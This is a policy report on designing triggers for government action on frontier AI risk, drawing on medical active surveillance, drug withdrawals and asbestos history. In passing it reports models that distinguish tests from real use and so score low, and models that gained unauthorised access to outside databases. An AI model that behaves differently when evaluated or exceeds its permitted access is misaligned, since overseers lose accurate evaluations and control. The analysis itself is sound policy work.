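# Designing triggers for government action on frontier AI risk, with evidence from medical surveillance and regulatory history

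## What it means to monitor first and act later

A monitor-then-act regime is a policy of observing a risk and intervening only when stated signs appear. Doctors use one when they leave a small, slow-growing tumour untreated and retest it at intervals. Bank supervisors, drug regulators and public health agencies use them too. Since about 2023, companies and governments have been building such regimes for the most advanced artificial intelligence, where experts dispute the size of the danger and acting too early or too late can do serious harm. Whether such a regime works depends on what somebody measures, which reading counts as bad, who must then do what, and how long all of it takes.

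### Frontier AI and the four risks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code, analysing images or operating a computer. Developers train it, rather than programming each skill, by running huge amounts of data through a network of simple connected units while an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the outputs. Those strengths, called weights, are in effect the model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it and often remove the restrictions that the developer trained into it. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international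 bodies. Because of this cost, only a few companies build them, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

Most regimes name some or all of four risks. The main worry with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply the expertise to make them. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, pointed out that few people know how to make such a weapon and fewer still would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people who know how. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

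The evidence for cyberattack is firmer. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems could not yet operate this way, though they were improving at the relevant skills.

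AI that speeds up AI research differs from the other risks because it need not injure anyone directly. It means the other dangers could arrive sooner, leaving regulators less time to notice them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists these four risks as the areas for compulsory testing.

### Tests, company policies and if-then commitments

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or a precursor of it. The ideal test for biological weapons would give ordinary people a basic laboratory and the model, then compare their success at producing and releasing a pathogen with that of a control group. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators need substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, and when Karnofsky wrote they mostly asked models questions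 about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these easier tests is probably far from dangerous, but one that does well might still be useless to a terrorist. Low scores can also mislead, because the same model may do better with other prompts or tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules tying model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. OpenAI's is typical. Once a model reaches a "High" capability level, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, the company must have safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have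 them during development. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a policy, but the developer still chooses the thresholds and can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic has done.

These policies are based on if-then commitments, which Karnofsky's primer described when only three developers had detailed versions. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has some dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development until they are in place. His example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant experience. If a model's advice would give that person a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may release the model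 only in ways that would reliably stop someone from extracting the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. If it can do neither, it should not even keep the model.

Part of the appeal was political, since people who expected the capability within a year and people who never expected it could sign the same promise. Its burdensome requirements would take effect only if the capability appeared. The newsletter Transformer argued in 2024 that anyone sincere about "evidence-based" AI policy ought to offer such triggers, and that those who refused might not want any regulation.

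A signal is anything measured or reported that carries information about how close a danger is, such as the evaluation results in the example. A threshold is the value of a signal at which the regime's response changes, which in the example is the 10% chance. A trigger joins a signal and a threshold to a named action and a named actor. Without a named actor, it is only a statement of concern. Response delay is the total time from a real change in risk to a working intervention, including detection, confirmation, decision and implementation. In the example, the delay begins when the model acquires the skill. Weeks may pass before anyone tests for it, and more while people argue over the result, and building the safeguards may take far longer than the argument.

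### The case for waiting

Evidence about AI's effects on society arrives more slowly than new AI models do. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". One side of the dilemma is that early rules may be useless or harmful, and then hard to remove. Amodei describes facing this problem at Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024 the company believed that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but could not say what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have produced paperwork while missing the real danger. So Anthropic backed transparency rules first, reasoning that disclosure would supply the evidence for better-targeted laws later.

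Vague concepts make the problem worse. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica admits to thinking a catastrophe unlikely and to preferring existing law, but the question is still fair. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted the danger itself, telling Scientific American in 2026 that he saw no real cause for concern in warnings that AI would accelerate its own development.

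Economists argue that when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way, being able to wait is valuable because the decision-maker can learn more before committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea, known as real options, to firms deciding when to adopt AI. A government is in a somewhat similar position. It can seldom repeal a law quickly, and it cannot undo the delay that a mistaken halt would cause to medical research. If the danger never appears, a monitor-then-act regime will have required little more than testing and planning.

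### The case against waiting

The options argument has conditions that a regulator may struggle to meet. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a caution from the management literature that waiting is a real option only for someone with a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime and a meaningful decision still to make. A government without legal powers over AI lacks that right. Its losses also have no obvious limit, because nobody can recall published model weights or undo a pandemic.

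*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad for society, though nobody yet knows which, and whose scale can go up but never down. People learn about it either by scaling it up, which risks locking in a harmful technology, or by letting time pass at a fixed scale, which delays the benefits. Keeping the scale low has option value because evidence of harm may arrive later. In the model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. This assumes that the regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap, which is a large assumption for AI. The model still shows a flaw in the usual argument for patience. If a regulator holds back while developers do not, the technology keeps growing, and the option the regulator meant to preserve shrinks.

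This is urgent because AI can advance faster than Congress can legislate. According to Amodei, AI went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. Transformer made the same point about tripwires. If lawmakers wait until a model crosses one and then need 24 months to legislate, the law may come too late. For the worst risks, lawmakers would not have conclusive evidence until the catastrophe had happened.

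Waiting can also mean postponing safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the hazard at time $t$ as $h(F(t))e^{-S(t)}$, where danger depends on capability $F$ and falls as safety knowledge $S$ builds up, and considers when to insert a fixed period of extra learning. Delaying that period leaves earlier development with less protection. Learning first is best if research productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value. Postponing is better only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date.

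Amodei's company concluded that transparency rules were the right approach for the conditions of 2023 and 2024. He now says that the risks have clearly arrived and that transparency is no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legal limits on the speed of development, though not for a pause. Such limits would bind his company but might also protect it from rivals. Sceptics read his warnings as business strategy, but the cyber incidents are documented regardless of his motives.

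Neither case holds for every risk. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives fraud as an example where reacting may be good enough, since early losses would push banks to improve their detection before the damage grew very large. Waiting is defensible there because the first harms are small and banks can learn from them. A released pathogen gives no such chance to learn from small harms. For such risks, waiting makes sense only if the warning comes before the harm and leaves enough time to act.

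### Active surveillance and watchful waiting

Medicine has separate names for two policies that both look like doing nothing. In prostate cancer, active surveillance means testing patients on a schedule and intending to give curative treatment if the disease progresses. *The Lancet Commission on prostate cancer* describes the tests as some mix of scans, clinical examination and measurements of PSA, a protein in the blood. Treatment starts if, for example, a repeat biopsy shows a higher-grade tumour or the cancer spreads beyond the prostate. The policy assumes that the patient will be fit enough for surgery or radiotherapy if treatment is needed.

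Watchful waiting is looser observation. Doctors treat mainly when symptoms appear, and by then they usually aim for comfort and control instead of cure. It suits men who will probably die of old age or another illness before prostate cancer kills them. Lodder, Mulder and colleagues (2026), in *Who, When, and How*, followed 537 such men in Rotterdam. Over 18 years, an estimated 84% of the low-risk men died of other causes and 6% died of prostate cancer. Among the high-risk men, 36% died of prostate cancer. The symptoms that prompt treatment, such as a broken bone or a compressed spinal cord, can appear without warning.

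Active surveillance and watchful waiting are easy to confuse. The Rotterdam trial recorded both as "conservative" management, so Lodder and colleagues had to work out afterwards which men had been on which, using clues such as repeat biopsies. Regular follow-up does not turn watchful waiting into active surveillance. About 88% of the men on watchful waiting had follow-up in the first year, typically about every six months, yet the major guidelines give little detail on which findings should start treatment.

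A regulator can also mistake watchful waiting for active surveillance. A government that collects reports of AI incidents, and would begin drafting a law only if they became bad enough, is practising watchful waiting. Regularly collecting company safety documents as well does not change this if nothing in them obliges anyone to act. Active surveillance would require scheduled tests that can detect a problem before anyone has been hurt, and a remedy that still works at that point and that somebody is ready to use. Doctors can justify watchful waiting when a patient will probably die of something else, but governments have no acceptable equivalent of that justification for a society.

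### Four ways of being too late

A regime that monitors first and acts later can respond too late in four ways, which need different fixes. For example, a better test does little to help if the government understood the last warning and ignored it. Real disasters often involve more than one of these failures.

1. The signal was never measured. Nobody ran the test or collected the reports, or the danger lay outside everything on the list. In Rotterdam 12% of the men on watchful waiting had no recorded follow-up in the first year, though irregular follow-up was also one of the clues used to put men in that group. An AI model whose developer never tests it for a dangerous skill is in the same position.

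2. Somebody measured the signal but misread it. The data existed and people drew the wrong conclusion, usually a comforting one. A low score from a model that evaluators prompted badly belongs here, as does a low score from a model that behaves differently under test.

3. People understood the signal, but nobody acted. The warning reached someone who grasped it, and then no one had the duty, the power or the will to respond. A threshold with no named actor invites this.

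4. Action came after the best remedy was gone. *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* notes the risk in delaying cancer treatment: the disease may worsen until treatment is no longer feasible. A government that restricts a model after its weights have spread across the internet faces the same loss. This can happen even when everyone measures, interprets and decides correctly, if the response delay is longer than the time the danger allows.

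## When waiting has been safe in medicine, and when it has not

Before deciding to wait, a regulator should ask whether waiting is defensible for the risk in question. Medicine has unusually good evidence on this, because doctors have monitored thousands of patients under written rules and counted how many came to harm. The results differ a lot by disease. Waiting has gone well for low-risk prostate cancer and fairly well for some rectal cancers. Waiting now looks worse for a severely narrowed heart valve, and doctors stopped delaying treatment for HIV after a large trial.

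The harm from waiting is hard to measure, because a man whose cancer spreads during surveillance might have had the same outcome after immediate surgery. Showing how much harm the delay caused requires a comparison with similar patients who were treated early, and for some groups of patients nobody has made that comparison.

### Low-risk prostate cancer

Screening finds many prostate tumours that would never have caused problems, and surgery and radiotherapy can damage bladder, bowel and sexual function. Active surveillance delays those side effects and often avoids them. *Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* (de Vos, Luiting and Roobol, 2023) reports that most early programmes measured PSA every 3 to 12 months and did a rectal examination every 6 to 12 months. They also repeated the needle biopsy within the first year and then every one to three years.

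Doctors moved a man to treatment if the tumour felt more advanced on examination, or if a repeat biopsy found more cancer or a higher grade, meaning more aggressive-looking cells. Most programmes also treated men whose PSA was rising fast, for example doubling in under three years. That trigger did badly, and researchers at Johns Hopkins could find no speed of PSA rise that reliably predicted a worse biopsy. In PRIAS, an international programme, 46% of the men who had their prostates removed because of a fast-rising PSA turned out to have favourable disease. The PSA blood test is cheap but noisy, and most major programmes now respond to a fast rise with more tests. Doctors decide whom to treat mainly from the biopsy.

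Some of the best long-term figures come from Canary PASS, a study of 2,155 men at 10 North American centres. According to Hinze in *Active surveillance for prostate cancer*, the men had PSA tests every three to six months and an early confirmatory biopsy. About 90% had the lowest grade of cancer when they joined. *Long-Term Outcomes in Patients Using Protocol-Directed Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* (2024) estimates that within ten years of diagnosis, 43% had a biopsy showing a higher grade and 49% had received treatment. By then, an estimated 1.4% had metastasis (cancer that had spread to other parts of the body) and 0.1% had died of prostate cancer. The study recorded 21 men with metastases and three deaths from the disease. Median follow-up was 7.2 years, so most of the men had not yet reached year ten.

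Men treated later did no worse than men treated earlier. Doctors treated 425 men after the confirmatory biopsy, typically 1.5 years after diagnosis, and 396 after a later biopsy, typically 4.6 years after diagnosis. Five years after treatment, the cancer had returned in 11% of the first group and 8% of the second. This is reassuring, though the men treated later may have had slower-growing cancers. PASS also had no group treated immediately, and some of the 21 men who developed metastases would probably have developed them anyway. Its 1.4% metastasis rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the harm from delay in these men.

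Results outside specialist centres look similar. *Long-term outcomes of active surveillance for clinically localized prostate cancer* followed 329 men, mostly patients of office-based urologists, and found metastases in 2.1% after a median of 7.7 years. But safety depends on which men are chosen. Ventimiglia, Bill-Axelson and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes Among Men Undergoing Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer in Sweden*, studied 23,655 men and found that those diagnosed before 60 with intermediate-risk disease had a high risk of dying from prostate cancer and gained little time free of treatment.

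Unlike PASS, the British ProtecT trial compared monitoring with treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy and followed them for a median of 15 years. Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every 6 to 12 months after that. A 50% rise in PSA within 12 months, or any concern from the patient or doctor, triggered a review, which could lead to further tests, treatment or continued monitoring.

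Metastases developed in 9.4% of the monitored men, against 4.7% after surgery and 5.0% after radiotherapy. About one monitored man in 22 therefore developed a metastasis that early treatment would have prevented or postponed. Prostate cancer killed 3.1% of the monitored men, 2.2% of those who had surgery and 2.9% of those who had radiotherapy, a difference that chance could easily produce. With only 45 deaths, the data were consistent with anything from a 69% lower death rate with surgery than with monitoring to a 39% higher one. Some men lived for 10 to 20 years after their cancer spread, and newer drugs probably helped. Even so, 12.7% of the monitored men needed long-term hormone therapy, compared with 7 to 8% of the others.

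Two differences could explain why ProtecT's monitored men developed so many more metastases than the men in PASS. ProtecT's monitoring was weaker, because the protocol had no scheduled repeat biopsies, and its patients were at higher risk. More than three-quarters of them seemed to have low-risk disease at the start, but about a third were at intermediate or high risk by modern methods. The trial cannot separate the two explanations, and both are warnings to anyone who plans to rely on surveillance.

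### Disease that the first biopsy missed

A biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate. When a later biopsy finds a higher grade, the cancer may have worsened, or the earlier biopsy may have missed the higher-grade part. The distinction matters for design because more frequent testing helps catch cancer that worsens, while a better initial test helps catch what the first biopsy would have missed.

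Li, Denton and colleagues (2020) tried to separate higher-risk disease that biopsies had missed from disease that developed later, using four large cohorts, in *Comparison of biopsy under‐sampling and annual progression using hidden markov models*. Their model assumes that each man has either favourable or higher-risk disease, which cannot be observed directly. Some men move from the first state to the second each year, and PSA tests and biopsies give imperfect evidence of which state they are in. Men who had their prostates removed provided firmer evidence, since pathologists could examine the whole organ. Li and colleagues estimated that 6 to 8% of men already had higher-risk disease when they joined, that another 7 to 12% developed it each year, and that a single biopsy detected it in 72 to 79% of the men who had it.

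Of every 1,000 men who join PRIAS, an estimated 65 or so already have higher-risk disease, and about 79 more develop it in the first year. A biopsy at the end of that year is equally likely to detect the disease in either group, so about 45% of what looks like progression is disease that the first biopsy missed.

Studies that simply repeat the biopsy find more cancers of a higher grade than first diagnosed. In *Confirmatory biopsy for the assessment of prostate cancer in men*, 34% of 166 men moved to a higher grade, typically after six months, which is too soon for much true progression. *Value of a confirmatory re‐biopsy as part of a modern risk stratified* reports 37.5%, even though doctors had used imaging to guide the original diagnosis. Different entry rules probably explain some of the gap with Li and colleagues. For example, 35 of the 166 men had a PSA of 10 or more, which would have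 excluded them from several of the big programmes. Of the 25 men whose grade a second biopsy confirmed, only two later progressed and had treatment. The numbers are small, but a thorough check at the start seems to prevent many later surprises.

Li and colleagues also simulated different schedules. Yearly biopsies found higher-risk disease about four or five months after it arose, but patients had roughly 9 to 13 of them by age 75. Biopsies at one year and then every three years reduced the number to four or five but lengthened the delay to about two years. Doctors can tolerate such gaps between biopsies because the disease grows slowly, and Fred Hutch's *New support for active surveillance of prostate cancer* (2018), drawing on another comparison of four cohorts, describes a biopsy every two years as acceptable.

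### Rectal cancer after a complete response

Chemotherapy and radiotherapy sometimes make a rectal tumour disappear, as far as doctors can tell from scans and a camera examination. Surgeons used to remove that part of the bowel anyway. Under a policy known as watch and wait, they operate only if the tumour regrows, so more patients keep the muscle that controls the bowel.

Regrowth is common. An international database of 880 patients recorded it in 25% within two years, according to *Changes in surgical therapies for rectal cancer over the past 100 years*. *Nonoperative management of rectal cancer* gives a range of 15 to 36% for other series. In the database, 97% of regrowths were in the bowel wall, where a camera can find them. Surgery usually still works after regrowth. *Non-Operative Management of Patients with Rectal Cancer* reports that surgeons could operate on more than 90% of patients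 with regrowth. In the LARCT-US study, described in *Locoregional and systemic control after total neoadjuvant therapy with short-course radiotherapy*, 21 of 62 watched patients had a regrowth, and surgeons removed every one completely.

Distant spread is more worrying. In the database, it occurred in 18% of patients with regrowth and 5% of those without. In LARCT-US, it occurred in six of the 21 patients with regrowth and two of the other 41. The cancer may have spread because surgery was delayed. But tumours that regrow may also be more aggressive from the start, in which case they would have spread even with immediate surgery.

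*Nonoperative management of rectal cancer* concludes that nobody knows how much the delay contributes, because there is no proper control group. Compared with patients who have a regrowth, those whose tumours never return responded better to treatment, and those whose tumours never disappeared responded worse. The indirect evidence is fairly comforting. *A management of patients achieving clinical complete response after neoadjuvant therapy* cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in distant spread between watching and operating. If delay caused the whole gap between 18% and 5%, it would harm about 3 in every 100 patients who wait, since only a quarter have a regrowth, but the true figure could be close to zero.

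The test at entry is often wrong here too. *The watch-and-wait strategy versus surgical resection for rectal cancer patients* compared 94 watched patients with 94 who had surgery despite an apparent complete response. Pathologists found remaining tumour in 46 of the surgical patients, while only 14 of the watched patients had a regrowth. Survival was not significantly worse among the watched patients, even though many of the responses judged complete evidently were not.

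### Severe aortic stenosis without symptoms

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. When it was severe but caused no symptoms, doctors usually checked the patient regularly and replaced the valve once symptoms or another sign listed in the guidelines appeared. Symptoms are a lagging signal because the narrowing is already affecting the patient when they appear.

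The EARLY TAVR trial compared this policy with immediate replacement, in which doctors thread a new valve through an artery in the leg. It enrolled 901 patients with an average age of 76, and about nine in ten took an exercise test to confirm that they had no symptoms. Over a median of 3.8 years, 45.3% of the surveillance group died, had a stroke or had an unplanned hospital stay for a heart or circulation problem. The figure for early replacement was 26.8%, according to *A Contemporary Approach to the Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, which attributes the benefit mainly to fewer hospital stays.

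That gap overstates the harm of waiting. *Early Intervention vs Conservative Management in Severe Asymptomatic Aortic Stenosis* explains that the investigators counted any valve replacement in the surveillance group within six months as an unplanned hospital stay. This applied to 105 patients, and only about 202 in the group had any event, so up to half of those 202 may have counted as failures because they received the treatment that surveillance was supposed to lead to.

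Evidence from other trials also favors early surgery but is not conclusive. In AVATAR, a trial of 157 patients described in *Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, 23% of patients who had early surgery died or had a major cardiac event, compared with 46.8% of those under surveillance. *Aortic Valve Replacement for Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, which compares four trials, reports that EVOLVED found no difference in deaths or unplanned hospital stays for aortic stenosis.

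Perhaps the more telling result is that the patients gained little time by waiting. In EARLY TAVR, 87% of the surveillance group had the valve replaced anyway, after a median of 11 months, whereas half the men in PASS had avoided treatment for a decade. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation and Replacement* questions whether the EARLY TAVR patients' disease had really progressed or whether knowing about a potentially lethal condition made them quicker to seek treatment. They also had less to gain from putting off the valve procedure, because only 0.9% of patients died within 30 days of it.

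### HIV and the CD4 threshold

HIV destroys CD4 cells, which the immune system needs, and doctors once delayed treatment until a patient's CD4 count fell below a threshold. In Haiti in the mid-2000s, the threshold was 200 cells per microlitre of blood, according to *Long‐term mortality after tuberculosis treatment among persons living with HIV in Haiti*. Experts disagreed for years about the right threshold. The START trial's community advisers wanted an answer from a trial instead of from expert opinion. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* cites some critics who thought the existing data already justified treating nearly everyone.

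START enrolled 4,685 people in 35 countries, all with counts above 500. Half began treatment immediately. The others waited until their count fell to 350, or until they developed AIDS or another condition that required the drugs, according to *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy on risk of severe bacterial*. In May 2015 the trial's monitoring board concluded that the trial had answered its question. Immediate treatment had cut the risk of serious illness or death by 57% compared with waiting, as Babiker, Lundgren and colleagues (2022) report in *LB2305. Long Term Benefits from Early Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV Infection*.

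This result is awkward for anyone who designs thresholds, because the count was easy to measure, the trigger was clear and the drugs still worked at 350. *Antiretroviral treatment regardless of CD4 count* explains that the trial also counted cancers, serious heart disease, and kidney and liver failure. A patient could be well above the threshold and already face a higher risk of serious illness, so even an accurate count could be falsely reassuring.

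Some HIV patients could have safely waited to start treatment. Schechter (2018), in *Prioritization of antiretroviral therapy in patients with high CD4 counts*, argues that people under 30, for example, had a very low risk of getting worse over the next two or three years. But young people without symptoms were also more likely to drop out of care, so the patients whose disease was best suited to waiting were among the least likely to come back for the next test.

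### The conditions for safe waiting

Waiting makes sense only if early action has real drawbacks. Prostate surgery can permanently damage a man's quality of life, so avoiding it is worth some risk. Better HIV drugs and less invasive valve replacement reduced the drawbacks of early treatment, which weakened the case for waiting. Where early action does have real drawbacks, four further conditions separate the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

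**The disease is slow and its course is known.** Doctors know how prostate cancer behaves over 15 years because they have watched it for that long. The first PRIAS report gave disease-specific survival of 100%, but median follow-up was only 1.6 years, and *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns against reading this as proof of long-term safety. In a Toronto group that included some men at intermediate risk, estimated disease-specific survival was 98.1% at 10 years and 94.3% at 15.

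**The test must be sensitive enough for the speed of the disease.** A prostate biopsy misses about a quarter of higher-risk disease. That would be unacceptable in a fast-growing cancer, but in a slow-growing one doctors can repeat the biopsy. If each biopsy misses a quarter of cases at random, two in a row miss only one case in 16. The test must also track the right harm, which the CD4 count in HIV failed to do.

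Waiting is safe only if the remedy still works when used late, because no amount of testing can make up for one that has stopped working. Surgeons can still remove most regrown rectal tumours, and the men in PASS who had treatment later did about as well as those who had it earlier.

**Active surveillance depends on patients attending their tests and doctors following the protocol.** *Real-world monitoring strategies and predictors guiding the transition from active surveillance* (Giannini, Mousa and colleagues, 2026) describes 89 men under surveillance for prostate cancer in Innsbruck. Among those who had surgery, only one turned out to have advanced disease. His PSA had passed 10, the clinic's threshold, in 2018 and again in 2021, but he had long gaps between tests, reportedly by his own choice, and never had a repeat biopsy. Doctors can also fail to follow the protocol. In a Brazilian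 survey, *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of active surveillance in prostate cancer among urologists* (Wroclawski, Amaral and colleagues, 2022), 27% of the 413 urologists who completed it did no confirmatory biopsy. Only about 8% of the urologists invited completed the survey, and the rest may be even less careful.

### How frontier AI measures up

Frontier AI does badly on the first condition because its abilities change quickly. Doctors would not schedule biopsies three years apart for a tumour that changed that fast. Rapid change also makes old evidence less useful. Men joined ProtecT between 1999 and 2009, and their 15-year results appeared in 2023, after doctors had adopted better scans and biopsies. Those results are still useful because prostate cancer itself is much the same disease. But a finding about one AI model may be a poor guide to the next, which may have different skills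 and tools.

Nobody knows how much a capability evaluation misses. Li and colleagues could estimate this for biopsies because pathologists had examined whole prostates after surgery. No such examination exists for an AI model, so a dangerous skill that evaluators fail to bring out may stay hidden until somebody uses it. Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises tests, or that evaluators keep prompting badly, can get a low score for the same reason every time. However, evaluators can run a model thousands of times without harming anyone, while doctors ration biopsies because they hurt and can cause infections.

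Whether a late remedy works depends heavily on how the developer released the model. A company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but it can do neither for copies of weights it has published. The type of harm also matters, because a late remedy can still work against fraud but not against a released pathogen.

Attendance is the condition governments can influence most. A patient usually wants to know if his cancer has worsened, but a company that could lose a product launch over a bad result has a motive to test less or to rewrite its policy. Doctors can only ask patients to return, whereas a government can require testing and send its own evaluators. This works only for developers it knows about and can reach.

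Even if all four conditions held, the medical figures would not apply directly to AI. PASS could report a 1.4% rate of metastasis because 2,155 men faced the risk separately. Each had some say in taking it, and if one man's cancer spread, the others were unaffected. A 1.4% chance of an AI catastrophe could be reckless for a society even if the same rate of metastasis is acceptable for a group of patients, because everyone would share a single gamble, including people who never agreed to it and stood to gain little.

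Regulators also have no cohort from which to learn the rate. ProtecT followed 1,643 men for 15 years and still could not settle whether monitoring led to more deaths. Nobody can assign some societies to early AI regulation and others to waiting. Regulators could compare AI models with one another, but only a few companies build the leading ones, often with similar methods, so the same unnoticed flaw could affect them all. For small and frequent harms such as fraud, regulators can build up a record something like medicine's. For a rare catastrophe, they will have to argue from mechanisms and near misses, and should leave a wider margin of safety than a doctor would.

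Waiting is hard to defend when the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself, but acting early need not mean halting development at once. Experience with HIV shows that it is better to start early when the remedy imposes little burden and delay does hidden damage. Protecting model weights from theft and preparing safeguards are fairly light burdens, so a regulator could require them before any alarm and reserve triggers for more burdensome steps. Experience with prostate biopsies also suggests doing a second, more thorough evaluation soon after the first, before anyone relies on a low score to schedule later ones.

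### The share harmed by delay

| Disease | Outcome with waiting | Outcome with early treatment | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (PASS) | 1.4% metastasis at 10 years | No comparison group | Probably no more than 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer (ProtecT) | 9.4% metastasis over a median of 15 years | 4.7% after surgery, 5.0% after radiotherapy | 4 to 5% developed metastases; no clear difference in deaths |
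| Rectal cancer after a complete response | 18% distant spread with regrowth, 5% without | No proper control group | About 3% if delay explains the whole gap; possibly near zero |
| Severe aortic stenosis (EARLY TAVR) | 45.3% died, had a stroke or had an unplanned hospital stay | 26.8% | 18.5% on the trial's count, which overstates it |
| HIV (START) | Higher risk of serious illness or death | 57% lower risk | More than half of the serious events among those who waited |

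## How late regulators have acted in the past

Governments have rarely had the written rules and comparison groups that let doctors measure the harm from waiting. Researchers can usually find only the dates of the first warning and the eventual action, and the gap between them is the closest available measure of regulatory delay. The largest collection of such dates is for medicines.

### Withdrawn medicines

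Drug regulation is close to a monitor-then-act regime. Regulators license a medicine, collect reports of harm while it is on sale, and can take it off the market. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) gathered every withdrawal they could find since 1950 from regulators' websites, medical journals, reference books and a World Health Organization (WHO) database. They started with 644 products and excluded some, including herbal and over-the-counter products and those that companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they counted the years from the earliest published report of the reaction that led to the withdrawal until any country first withdrew the drug.

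| Interval | All drugs: median (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2 to 20) | 4 years (1 to 10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1 to 15) | 3 years (0 to 8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6 to 34) | 10 years (3 to 19) |

The delays varied widely around the median. Some drugs were withdrawn in the same calendar year as the first report, while a quarter of all the drugs stayed on sale everywhere for at least 15 years after it.

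Regulators have improved less than the table suggests. Among drugs launched after 1960, reports of harm came progressively sooner after launch, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Earlier reports did not lead to quicker decisions either. Onakpoya and colleagues note that from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, against just over half for the whole set. Part of that difference may be an artefact. The last withdrawal in the data dates from 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within eight years. This bias makes recent regulators look faster, yet the data still show no consistent improvement.

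The six-year delay does not necessarily mean that regulators were negligent. In 71% of cases, the evidence for withdrawal consisted of case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients, and a regulator can seldom tell from one such report whether the drug caused the harm. But the six-year figure also leaves out some of the delay. It starts at the first published report, which may come well after the first injury because doctors often fail to report reactions. It ends at the first withdrawal in any country, yet only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Either patients elsewhere kept taking a dangerous drug or one regulator banned a useful one, and we cannot tell which from the dates.

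### Asbestos, 1898 to 1998

Some delays are far longer. The European Environment Agency, which advises EU governments, collected 14 histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did. One of the histories, Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, deals mainly with Britain.

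Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease who said that, of the ten people working in his room when he started, he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were said to be doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the story of the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, again to little effect.

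Britain's Factory Department investigated asbestos twice more in the 1910s and found too little evidence to go further. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada thought the evidence was strong enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. The first health survey of British asbestos workers, in 1930, found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of 363 workers and in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job. These figures were probably too low, since the survey missed everyone who had left because of ill health.

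The government responded within a year. Its 1931 rules on dust were the first in the world, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not protect people who worked with the finished product, such as insulation fitters, who faced greater risks. The authorities brought two prosecutions under the rules in 37 years.

In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study showing that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They traced earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Yet Britain's 1969 dust limit took no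 account of either cancer. The government tightened the rules in the 1980s, after a television documentary about a woman dying of mesothelioma at 47, and adopted a complete ban in 1998.

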